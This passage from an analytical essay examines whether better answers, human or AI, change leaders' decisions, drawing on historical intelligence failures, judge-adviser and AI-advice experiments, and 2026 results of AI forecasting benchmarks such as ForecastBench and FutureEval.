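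2. **The leader believes it.** Stalin dismissed dozens of warnings that Germany would invade in 1941.
3. **The leader's staff understand it.** Late in 1944, as Pogue, in *The Ardennes Campaign*, recalled, the Allies learned that German units had strict orders to save petrol. They concluded that Germany was running out, when it was saving petrol for an attack.
4. **It changes a decision.** Hitler told the Finnish leader Mannerheim in 1942 that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union possessed. According to Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, he added that he would have invaded anyway.
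5. **Somebody carries the decision out.** The British had the German plan for Crete but too few aircraft and heavy weapons to defeat it.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all five succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An AI that answered at once and explained its answers would help with timing and understanding. It could do much less for a leader who had already decided, or for an army without aircraft.

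### Stalin in June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers and destroyed much of the air force on the ground. By one count that Steury cites, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings. *Codeword Barbarossa* (Whaley, 1973) studied the warnings then known and attributed the surprise to deliberate German deception. The build-up was too large to hide, so the Germans offered harmless explanations for it. They also encouraged Stalin to expect an ultimatum first, which would have given him time to bargain. If two letters published in Russia are genuine, Hitler personally assured Stalin that the troops were in the east to escape British bombing and to disguise preparations for invading Britain.

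Stalin had his own reasons to doubt the warnings. He was sure that Hitler would not attack him before finishing the war with Britain. He distrusted Churchill and Roosevelt, who both stood to gain if he fought Germany. He was also so afraid of provoking Hitler that he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory. Steury argues that once Stalin believed in a plot to deceive him, he saw every ambiguous report as evidence of a larger plot, so further warnings could not persuade him.

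Stalin's intelligence officers also had good reason to agree with him. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered while suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin's views.

The warnings were not as clear as they look now. The Russian historian Kirill Anderson points out in the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that they gave different dates and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted one another. Steury adds that some of the German troop movements people later counted as signs of an invasion, such as those of July 1940, may have had nothing to do with one. Still, disagreement about the date was a poor reason to leave aircraft exposed near the border for weeks.

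### Israel in October 1973

Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egyptian president Nasser, offered his services to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, around 1969. Few intelligence services have known as much about an enemy before a war as Israel's did. According to Bruce Riedel's history for Brookings, *The anatomy of Israel's intelligence failure almost 45 years ago*, Marwan supplied material including the Egyptian army's complete order of battle and its detailed plan for crossing the Suez Canal.

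Marwan also reported, accurately at the time, that President Sadat would not attack until he had long-range bombers and Scud missiles to counter Israel's air force. This report became the basis for "the concept", Israeli military intelligence's fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. Sadat then changed his mind and decided that anti-aircraft missiles would protect a short advance across the canal. Marwan reported this too, but his earlier, accurate report had made the analysts harder to persuade, and they kept the older belief.

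A false alarm made later warnings easier to dismiss. In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence thought this very unlikely, but Israel called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join them. Zussia Keniezer, an analyst who listened from another room, concluded that war was coming on two fronts. His superior called him an alarmist and, at a meeting on 3 October, reminded Meir that his department had been right in May. She thanked him for calming her down.

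Marwan sent his last warning early on 5 October. Lappin reports in *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* that an urgent telegram from Marwan's handler, sent a day and a half before the war, was never passed on properly. The head of Mossad flew to London, met Marwan that night, and telephoned home at 3:40 the next morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at two that afternoon, four hours earlier than Marwan had predicted.

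Even Marwan had not known the date. He worked it out after a friend told him that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya. Of about 4,000 Egyptian prisoners the Israelis later questioned, 95% had learned of the war only on the morning it began. An AI would have had the same difficulty finding someone who knew, though it might have noticed the airline's movements sooner.

Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later claimed that Marwan was a double agent. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), most intelligence officers reject this because Marwan did warn Mossad. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, doubted Hussein's warning but still sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. This doubled the number of Israeli tanks there, and Riedel thinks it saved the position. Israel recovered and won the war militarily, but more than 2,600 Israelis died.

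### Arnhem and the Ardennes

Hinsley thought the Allies might have avoided their defeat at Arnhem and the surprise in the Ardennes if they had considered Ultra more carefully. The evidence is mixed in both cases.

In September 1944 Field Marshal Montgomery planned to drop airborne troops on a series of Dutch bridges, the furthest at Arnhem. Ritchie shows in *Arnhem* (2024) that decrypts of 5 and 6 September placed two SS armoured divisions in the area to rest and refit. General Dempsey, whose army would have to reach the bridges by road, wanted to cross the Rhine elsewhere. Montgomery refused, but agreed to use three airborne divisions instead of one. When Eisenhower's chief of staff later asked him to put a second division at Arnhem itself, Montgomery "waved my objections airily aside".

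So the warning changed the plan, but not by enough. Montgomery's staff believed the divisions were there but thought them too weak to matter. They were right that the divisions had almost no tanks. Most of the tanks that fought at Arnhem arrived from elsewhere after the landings, and improvised units of trainees, sailors and others made up much of the German force. The decrypts could not have revealed how quickly the Germans would assemble this force. Secrecy also contributed, because airborne officers received the information disguised as reports from prisoners and other sources. Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to take the Arnhem bridge, heard about the divisions only once, at an early briefing, and left them out of his plan.

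Before the Ardennes offensive of 16 December, the Allies failed to act on warnings partly because they trusted Ultra too much. German units kept radio silence and used telephone lines, and Bletchley Park broke the main army key in the west only three times in November. In 1946 Pogue had an assistant collate the Allied intelligence reports from September until the attack. Prisoners, patrols, spies and air reconnaissance had together given a good picture of the build-up. But Pogue found that staffs had grown used to getting answers from Ultra, and explained the other evidence away because they assumed Ultra would have revealed an attack. The Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties in the offensive, which delayed their plans for ending the war by four to six weeks.

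HistoryNet calls it a legend that Ultra gave no warning of the offensive, and Ralph Bennett also thought that commanders had misread what they received. A former GCHQ historian is more cautious in siginthistorian (2025), *Records and Memory*, noting that Bennett had seen only part of the evidence. The same post quotes Neil Webster, who studied German radio networks at Bletchley Park. He recalled that his unit had noticed a new, almost silent network linking the armoured divisions. They discussed reporting that it looked like preparation for an attack, but decided not to because they would look silly if they were wrong. If he remembered correctly, commanders never received this warning, but he was writing forty years later, and an account from 1945 is much less dramatic.

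### Israel before 7 October 2023

Israel studied the failure of 1973 for fifty years. In May 2022 its military intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan, which officials called Jericho Wall, for overrunning the army's Gaza Division and attacking Israeli communities near the border. According to The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7*, officials judged the plan too difficult for Hamas to carry out. On 7 October 2023 Hamas carried out a very similar attack and killed about 1,200 people.

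The plan never reached some of the people who most needed it. ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of it only after the attack, although he had previously run military intelligence and Southern Command. Some officers who did read it did not know that Israel had found an earlier version in 2018, which would have shown that Hamas had been working on it for years. The worst attack Southern Command had prepared for involved several dozen infiltrators at six to eight points.

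That summer and autumn, a noncommissioned officer in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was rehearsing the plan and could carry it out. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called this a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. The intelligence officer put off further discussion until after a holiday, and Hamas attacked before then.

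Accounts differ on how many people saw the danger. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, say that many junior analysts and border observers raised the alarm. Testimony reported by ynetnews mentions only two or three noncommissioned officers in military intelligence who insisted that Hamas could use the plan. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted by Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, thinks conformity was worse than in 1973, when many people inside military intelligence had warned of war. These accounts may change, because Israel had still not set up a state commission of inquiry by October 2026 (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

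The plan described how Hamas would attack, but not when or whether it would. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote it, opposed using it because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza. The Israeli officers who thought Hamas would not be so reckless reasoned much as he did.

### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence agencies forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead. In November 2021 William Burns, the CIA director, flew to Moscow to warn the Russian government against invading, and the American and British governments later made an unusual amount of their intelligence public. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

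France and Germany had seen much of the same intelligence and doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Many Europeans also remembered that the United States and Britain had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

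President Joe Biden was warned early that Russia would invade Ukraine, and he believed it, but the warning did not stop the war. He had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and Vladimir Putin evidently thought he could withstand sanctions. The warning helped allies prepare those sanctions and gave them time to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons. They might have sent more if they had also foreseen how well Ukraine would fight, but American officials thought Kyiv could fall within days.

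### Explanations that conflict

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had plenty of signals before Japan attacked in 1941, but these stood out from the noise only afterwards. This explanation fits the conflicting dates Stalin received well, but it fits Jericho Wall less well because the Israelis had picked out the right document and discussed it.

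The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who used intelligence, less often from analysts, and seldom from those who collected it. He thought every remedy had drawbacks. More warnings produce more false alarms, for example, and leaders learn to ignore an official whose job is to disagree. Israel's experience supports him. After 1973 an official inquiry recommended that several agencies make independent assessments. In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge its beliefs about Hamas, but they largely agreed with the prevailing view.

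Erik Dahl was more hopeful in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compared failures, including Pearl Harbor, with successes such as Midway and foiled terrorist plots. He found that general warnings were common before the failures too, but in the successes leaders had precise warning of a particular attack and were receptive to it. At Midway, Nimitz knew the place and the approximate date, and he trusted the codebreakers who told him.

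Dahl's explanation is the most useful for judging a question-answering AI because it separates what a better source could supply from what it could not. An AI might have given Israel the date of the attack as well as the plan. Receptiveness is harder to supply and to measure, since a researcher may call leaders receptive simply because they acted. Some of the foiled plots might also have collapsed on their own.

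Several of the doubters made a similar mistake that these explanations don't fully explain. They correctly judged that an attack would be a bad decision for the attacker, but wrongly concluded that it would not happen. Invading the Soviet Union led to Germany's ruin, the Ardennes offensive used up Germany's last reserves, and Saad was right about Gaza. An adviser that assumed opponents would act sensibly could make the same mistake however much it knew.

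### When doubt is reasonable

Leaders receive many warnings that turn out to be false, so disbelief is often correct. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given month is 2%. A source raises the alarm in 90% of the months when an attack is coming and in 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%.

A leader who doubts this source will be right about five times in six, but the warning can still justify precautions. If calling up the reserves does a tenth of the harm it would prevent in an attack, a 16% chance of attack justifies the call-up. Meir and Stalin could have taken more precautions without believing that war was likely.

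If the source raised false alarms in only 0.5% of quiet months, the chance that an alarm was right would rise to about 79%. A highly accurate AI could therefore overcome much of the doubt in these cases, provided that its owners had seen its record on similar questions. A long run of correct answers about engineering is weak evidence that an AI can predict surprise attacks. Marwan's record was excellent in most respects, but one false alarm still counted heavily against him. As in the Ardennes, a trusted source can also mislead people about whatever it doesn't cover.

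Churchill trusted decrypts and insisted on reading them himself instead of relying on summaries. In late March 1941, one showed that Germany had ordered armoured divisions from the Balkans to southern Poland just after Yugoslavia joined its alliance, then cancelled the move when a coup in Belgrade put Yugoslavia's membership in doubt. Churchill concluded that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union, while most of British military intelligence still doubted it. He warned Stalin in April but attributed the information to "a trusted agent" to protect the source, and Stalin had no reason to trust one of Churchill's agents.

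Leaders could also go wrong by trusting intelligence. In May 1941 Churchill read a decrypted German report that Rommel's troops were exhausted and short of supplies, and he pressed his commander in the Middle East to attack. The British attacked in May and again in June, and failed both times. The report was genuine, but it led Churchill to overestimate what the British could do.

Famous disasters are a poor sample for estimating how often leaders ignore good information. A surprise attack leads to inquiries, memoirs and lawsuits, while a warning that prevents one may leave little trace, and the attacker may deny having planned it. The Battle of the Atlantic gives a fairer sample, because Oehlen's figures cover position reports whether or not they led to anything. There the Allies seem to have achieved most of what the decrypts allowed. The staff who rerouted convoys received such reports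 constantly and could act on them easily, without giving up a cherished belief.

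## Experiments that gave people better answers

Experiments avoid the bias toward famous disasters, because a researcher decides who gets the information and then counts everyone's results.

### Tomorrow's newspaper

*When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment that Victor Haghani and James White, of the investment firm Elm Wealth, ran in November 2023. They gave 118 people, nearly all graduate students in finance or business, $50 each to bet on markets with advance knowledge of the news. Each player saw front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with the market prices blacked out. Players could bet on American shares and government bonds at the prices from before the news, and could bet up to 50 times their money in each market.

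The average player finished with $51.62. About 45% lost money and 16% lost everything, while 20% reached the maximum payout of $100. Players predicted the market's direction correctly in 51.5% of roughly 2,000 trades, barely better than a coin toss. They were right about bonds 56% of the time and about shares only 48% of the time, yet they made 40% more trades in shares than in bonds.

Haghani and White then invited five very successful traders to play, including the founder of a large hedge fund. They were right 63% of the time. On average they finished with 2.3 times their starting money, and none went bust. They passed up about a third of their chances to trade and bet heavily when the news seemed clear.

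Haghani and White credit most of this difference to the size of the bets. A simple example shows how much size can matter. Suppose a player is right 60% of the time and each bet wins or loses whatever the player stakes. In 30 bets the player would typically win 18 and lose 12. Staking a fifth of the money each time multiplies it by

1.2¹⁸ × 0.8¹² ≈ 1.83,

so $50 becomes about $91. Staking half of it each time multiplies it by

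1.5¹⁸ × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.36,

which leaves about $18. The information is equally good in both cases.

However, the study's calculations suggest that reading the news correctly mattered more for profit than sizing bets sensibly. If the students had made the same predictions but placed moderate, steady bets, they would have gained 10% on average instead of 3%, and nobody would have gone bust. Simple rules for interpreting the news, such as betting against bonds when the economy looked stronger, would have been right about 60% of the time. With the same steady bets, those rules would have produced a gain of 140%.

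Both comparisons probably overstate the better performers' advantage. Haghani and White set out their rules after the game, when they knew how the markets had moved. There were also only five traders, and they may have remembered some of the days from their own careers.

A question-answering AI could tell its owner whether bonds would rise, without the owner having to interpret anything. Six people who played the game online gained the same advantage by replaying it until they knew every price change. They then bet the maximum each time and multiplied their money 70,575 times. In a real market, bets that large would move prices and attract attention. One group of traders bought companies' earnings announcements from hackers before publication. They still misjudged some of the price changes, but made a decent return until the American financial regulator caught them.

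### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists measure uptake more directly in judge-adviser experiments. A participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, an adviser says 300 km, and the person's final answer is 239 km. The person moved 39 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.39. It would be 0 for someone who ignored the advice and 1 for someone who adopted it completely.

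*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found that people move, on average, about 39% of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's, a weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 for advisers the researchers had described as poor and 0.48 for those they had described as good. If two independent estimates are equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5, so people give slightly too little weight to their equals. They lose much more accuracy with a better adviser, since a weight of 0.48 on a perfect adviser's estimate would leave them with 52% of their original error.

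*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people improve once they know how good an adviser is. Its 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the judgments of seven artificial advisers in turn. In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every trial. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, their accuracy rose by 16 points. It was still 6 points below the adviser's, so they would have done better by copying the adviser, and 12 points below what they could have achieved by combining the two judgments optimally.

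The participants had noticed that this adviser was better than they were. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told people beforehand how accurate both they and the adviser were, and they still made similar errors. A good record should therefore lead people to take more of an adviser's advice, but they may still not take enough of it.

Moving part of the way toward an adviser's estimate can still change a decision. If a minister puts the chance of an invasion at 20% and an AI's estimate is 90%, moving 39% of the way brings the minister to about 47%. A minister who would call up the reserves at any chance above 30% would then do so, but one who would wait for 50% would not.

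*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that the average weight people give to advice may come from a mixture of strategies. A group in which 39% of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it has the same average as one in which everyone moves 39% of the way toward it. If people do differ like this, it would matter a great deal to a government which kind of person was in charge.

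### Distrust of algorithms and preference for them

Some researchers have found that people prefer a human's judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate, which they call algorithm aversion. Others have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for the algorithm. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* associates aversion with Dietvorst and colleagues, and appreciation with Logg and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a review of this research, reports that people often turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while non-experts can give its advice a lot of weight.

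Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not need to be tailored to a particular person (described in MIT Sloan, 2025). For example, they liked it for predicting a product's sales, but often not for medical diagnosis. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled studies of 76,142 consumers and found a slight aversion to AI on average, of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

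These preferences are a poor guide to what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with either an AI or another person about how much money to give to charity, while a third group had no adviser. Participants rated the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but all three groups gave similar amounts. There is no correct amount to donate, so the participants weren't necessarily making a mistake. Still, an owner who praises an AI's advice may do what they would have done without it.

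### AI advice to cadets and executives

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

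When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been tested extensively. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets showed better judgment because of their military education and experience with AI. This may be right, but people's knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

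The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but this figure is almost certainly misleading as a measure of how often they refused a correction they needed. It represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, and the AI should have been right in about half of those trials. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, so a correct AI would have contradicted them in roughly 60 trials, or somewhat more under time pressure. Most of the 229 rejections must therefore have been cases where cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

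Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the rest talked with one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the executives and managers who talked with colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

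The summary reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025) attributes the worse predictions to the AI's authoritative tone and detailed answers, and to the lack of a sceptical colleague. The advice was probably also poor. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices for too long, and are too optimistic and overconfident. Everyone in the experiment also forecast the same share, Nvidia, so optimistic forecasts might have looked good if it had done better. The experiment shows that an AI that sounds confident can mislead experienced people, but it is little evidence of how they would use an AI that was usually right.

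### Earlier trials with entrepreneurs and forecasters

The most realistic trial used an older AI, GPT-4. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food shops. They gave one group an AI mentor that answered questions on WhatsApp, and the other a standard business guide. Over the next two months, they surveyed the owners about revenue and profits.

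On average the mentor made no clear difference. The best estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, though this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

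In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the gap arose because the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no such difference in the questions or the AI's answers, and attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to carry out. The AI mentor usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, so an owner had to judge which would work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* adds that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before. More practice or better advice might have helped them.

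AI gave clearer help with forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group had a GPT-4 assistant told to follow the methods of excellent forecasters. A second group had one told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both GPT-4 assistants reduced people's errors by 24% to 28%.

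Oddly, the biased assistant helped as much as the good one, partly because the good assistant's users did badly on one question about computing power on the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers chose to leave the question out after seeing the results.

People also seem to have resisted some of the worst advice. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly about the number of refugees and migrants, its forecast was 471% too high, but its users still did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have recognised that the number was absurd, or asked for background information and made their own estimates. The analysis also limited the effect of extreme errors, which could hide the errors of some people who believed the assistant.

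### Who gains most

Studies of customer support, business writing and programming have often found that AI helps the least skilled workers most. Advice seems to work differently. Otis and colleagues note that a writer can paste in a paragraph, but somebody has to carry out business advice. In Kenya the stronger business owners appeared to gain more, and in the newspaper game the experienced traders did far better. Schoenegger and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference in gains between more and less skilled forecasters.

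If this pattern holds for governments, exclusive access to an AI would help a capable government more than a badly run one. The documents the Stasi stole likewise helped most in industries that were already close to the Western level. An AI could narrow the gap by giving its user complete instructions and choosing which to follow, instead of offering five ideas to a user who is bad at choosing among them.

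People are only moderately good at recognising good advice. Zonca's participants gave more weight to accurate advisers, but also to advisers who merely sounded more confident. Using an AI can also make people misjudge their own performance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and that those who thought they knew the most about AI were the most overconfident.

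### From the laboratory to a government

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. The newspaper players could lose $50 they had just received, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. A minister trying to prevent a war would probably think harder, but would also have a policy and a reputation to defend. Many of the Kenyan owners chose badly even though their livelihoods were at stake.

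The experiments also tested individuals, whereas governments can train specialists and routinely act on their answers, as the Allies did when they steered convoys away from U-boats. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American corps using AI targeting software needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This suggests that an organisation can use AI far more fully than a student trying it for the first time, although it was not a controlled trial, and finding targets quickly is different from deciding which war to fight. However, none of the experiments included an opponent who could notice the advantage and respond.

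Perhaps most importantly, few of the advisers were much better than a good human expert. Nobody in these trials spent a year with an AI that was almost always right about questions that mattered to them. That record should make people trust it more, but it might also make them stop checking. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people followed wrong advice more often from consistently very accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

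## How accurate and how exclusive the best AI has been

By December 2026 no AI was almost always right about politics or war, but the best systems had become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. Several competing developers had built such systems, so nobody had this ability to themselves.

### How researchers score forecasts

One miss does not prove that an 80% forecast was wrong, so researchers score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts. Suppose someone gives a ceasefire an 80% chance, a minister's resignation 30% and a new treaty 90%. The ceasefire happens and the other two do not. The score is

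[(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.9)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 3 ≈ 0.31.

Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would score 0.25. This forecaster did worse, almost entirely because of one confident mistake.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so a fair test gives everyone the same ones. Ideally the questions are about future events, because an AI asked about the past may have learned the outcome in training or find it on the web.

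ForecastBench, the best-known test of this kind, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually good forecasting records. Half its questions ask how published data will move, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes. The other half come mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Someone who always gave a 68.9% chance to what then happened would match the superforecasters.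 The superforecasters and the best AI were each about 19 points above the score for always saying 50% and 31 points below a perfect score.

### The results of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, asks several models for forecasts, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, which is weaker support for parity. A year or two earlier, superforecasters were clearly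 more accurate than AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

Humans and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15%. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had won. But luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Partway through the summer cup, the bot that had come third in the spring was in about fortieth place. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition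 matches, although he works with Preseen and might be expected to give them more weight.

FutureEval is a stricter test. Metaculus gives bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers so that the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

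These points reflect the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave the outcome of a yes-or-no question 60%, a gap of 0.26 points means the bots gave it about 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which would put the bots at about 49%. Individual professionals still had a slight edge, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

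### Objections to the comparison

Much of an AI's apparent skill may come from reading other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools that specialised systems use, scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 71 by copying it.

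Anyone can look up a market price, so exclusive access to an AI that only repeats it gives the owner no advantage over rivals. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) estimates that general-purpose models added close to nothing beyond that price between 2024 and 2026, while superforecasters added far more. Cassi's system may be an exception. Of all the entries, it and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market, but even their improvement was modest. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

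The human side of the comparison is also old. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares constantly improving machines with forecasts that 39 people made once, in July 2024, while working mostly alone. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates, which makes them more accurate. The company has an obvious interest in making this criticism, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. FutureEval's professionals answer new questions each season, so its results are the better evidence that AI has nearly caught up.

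A more serious limitation for anyone seeking power is that most of the questions are only about what will happen. A government wants to know what will happen *if* it blockades a port or offers a treaty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

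Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI forecasts that war is more likely if the government calls up its reserves. That might be true only because governments tend to call up reserves when war is already coming. The call-up could still make the country safer. To give good advice, the AI has to separate the effect of a decision from the circumstances that lead people to make it. Researchers cannot rerun history to check the answer, so the Institute is using the computer strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

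Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did so. One such miss could be chance, but Alexander argues that forecasters have made the same error every year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a better record, with the typical forecast for 2025 close to the outcome on most tests. The median forecast for the best AI's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear miss was a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. If AI systems tend to underestimate AI progress, they would be poor guides to how soon rivals will catch up, which a group with exclusive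 access would badly need to know.

Leaders may also reject an unwelcome forecast, however good the forecaster's record. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters about the chance of an American-Chinese treaty to slow down AI, a policy his movement supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and he decided the question was outside their competence. He may have been right, since nobody has tested them much on such unusual events. But he noticed that he had dismissed them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

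### Answers that anyone can check

In mathematics, by contrast, people could check the AI's work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

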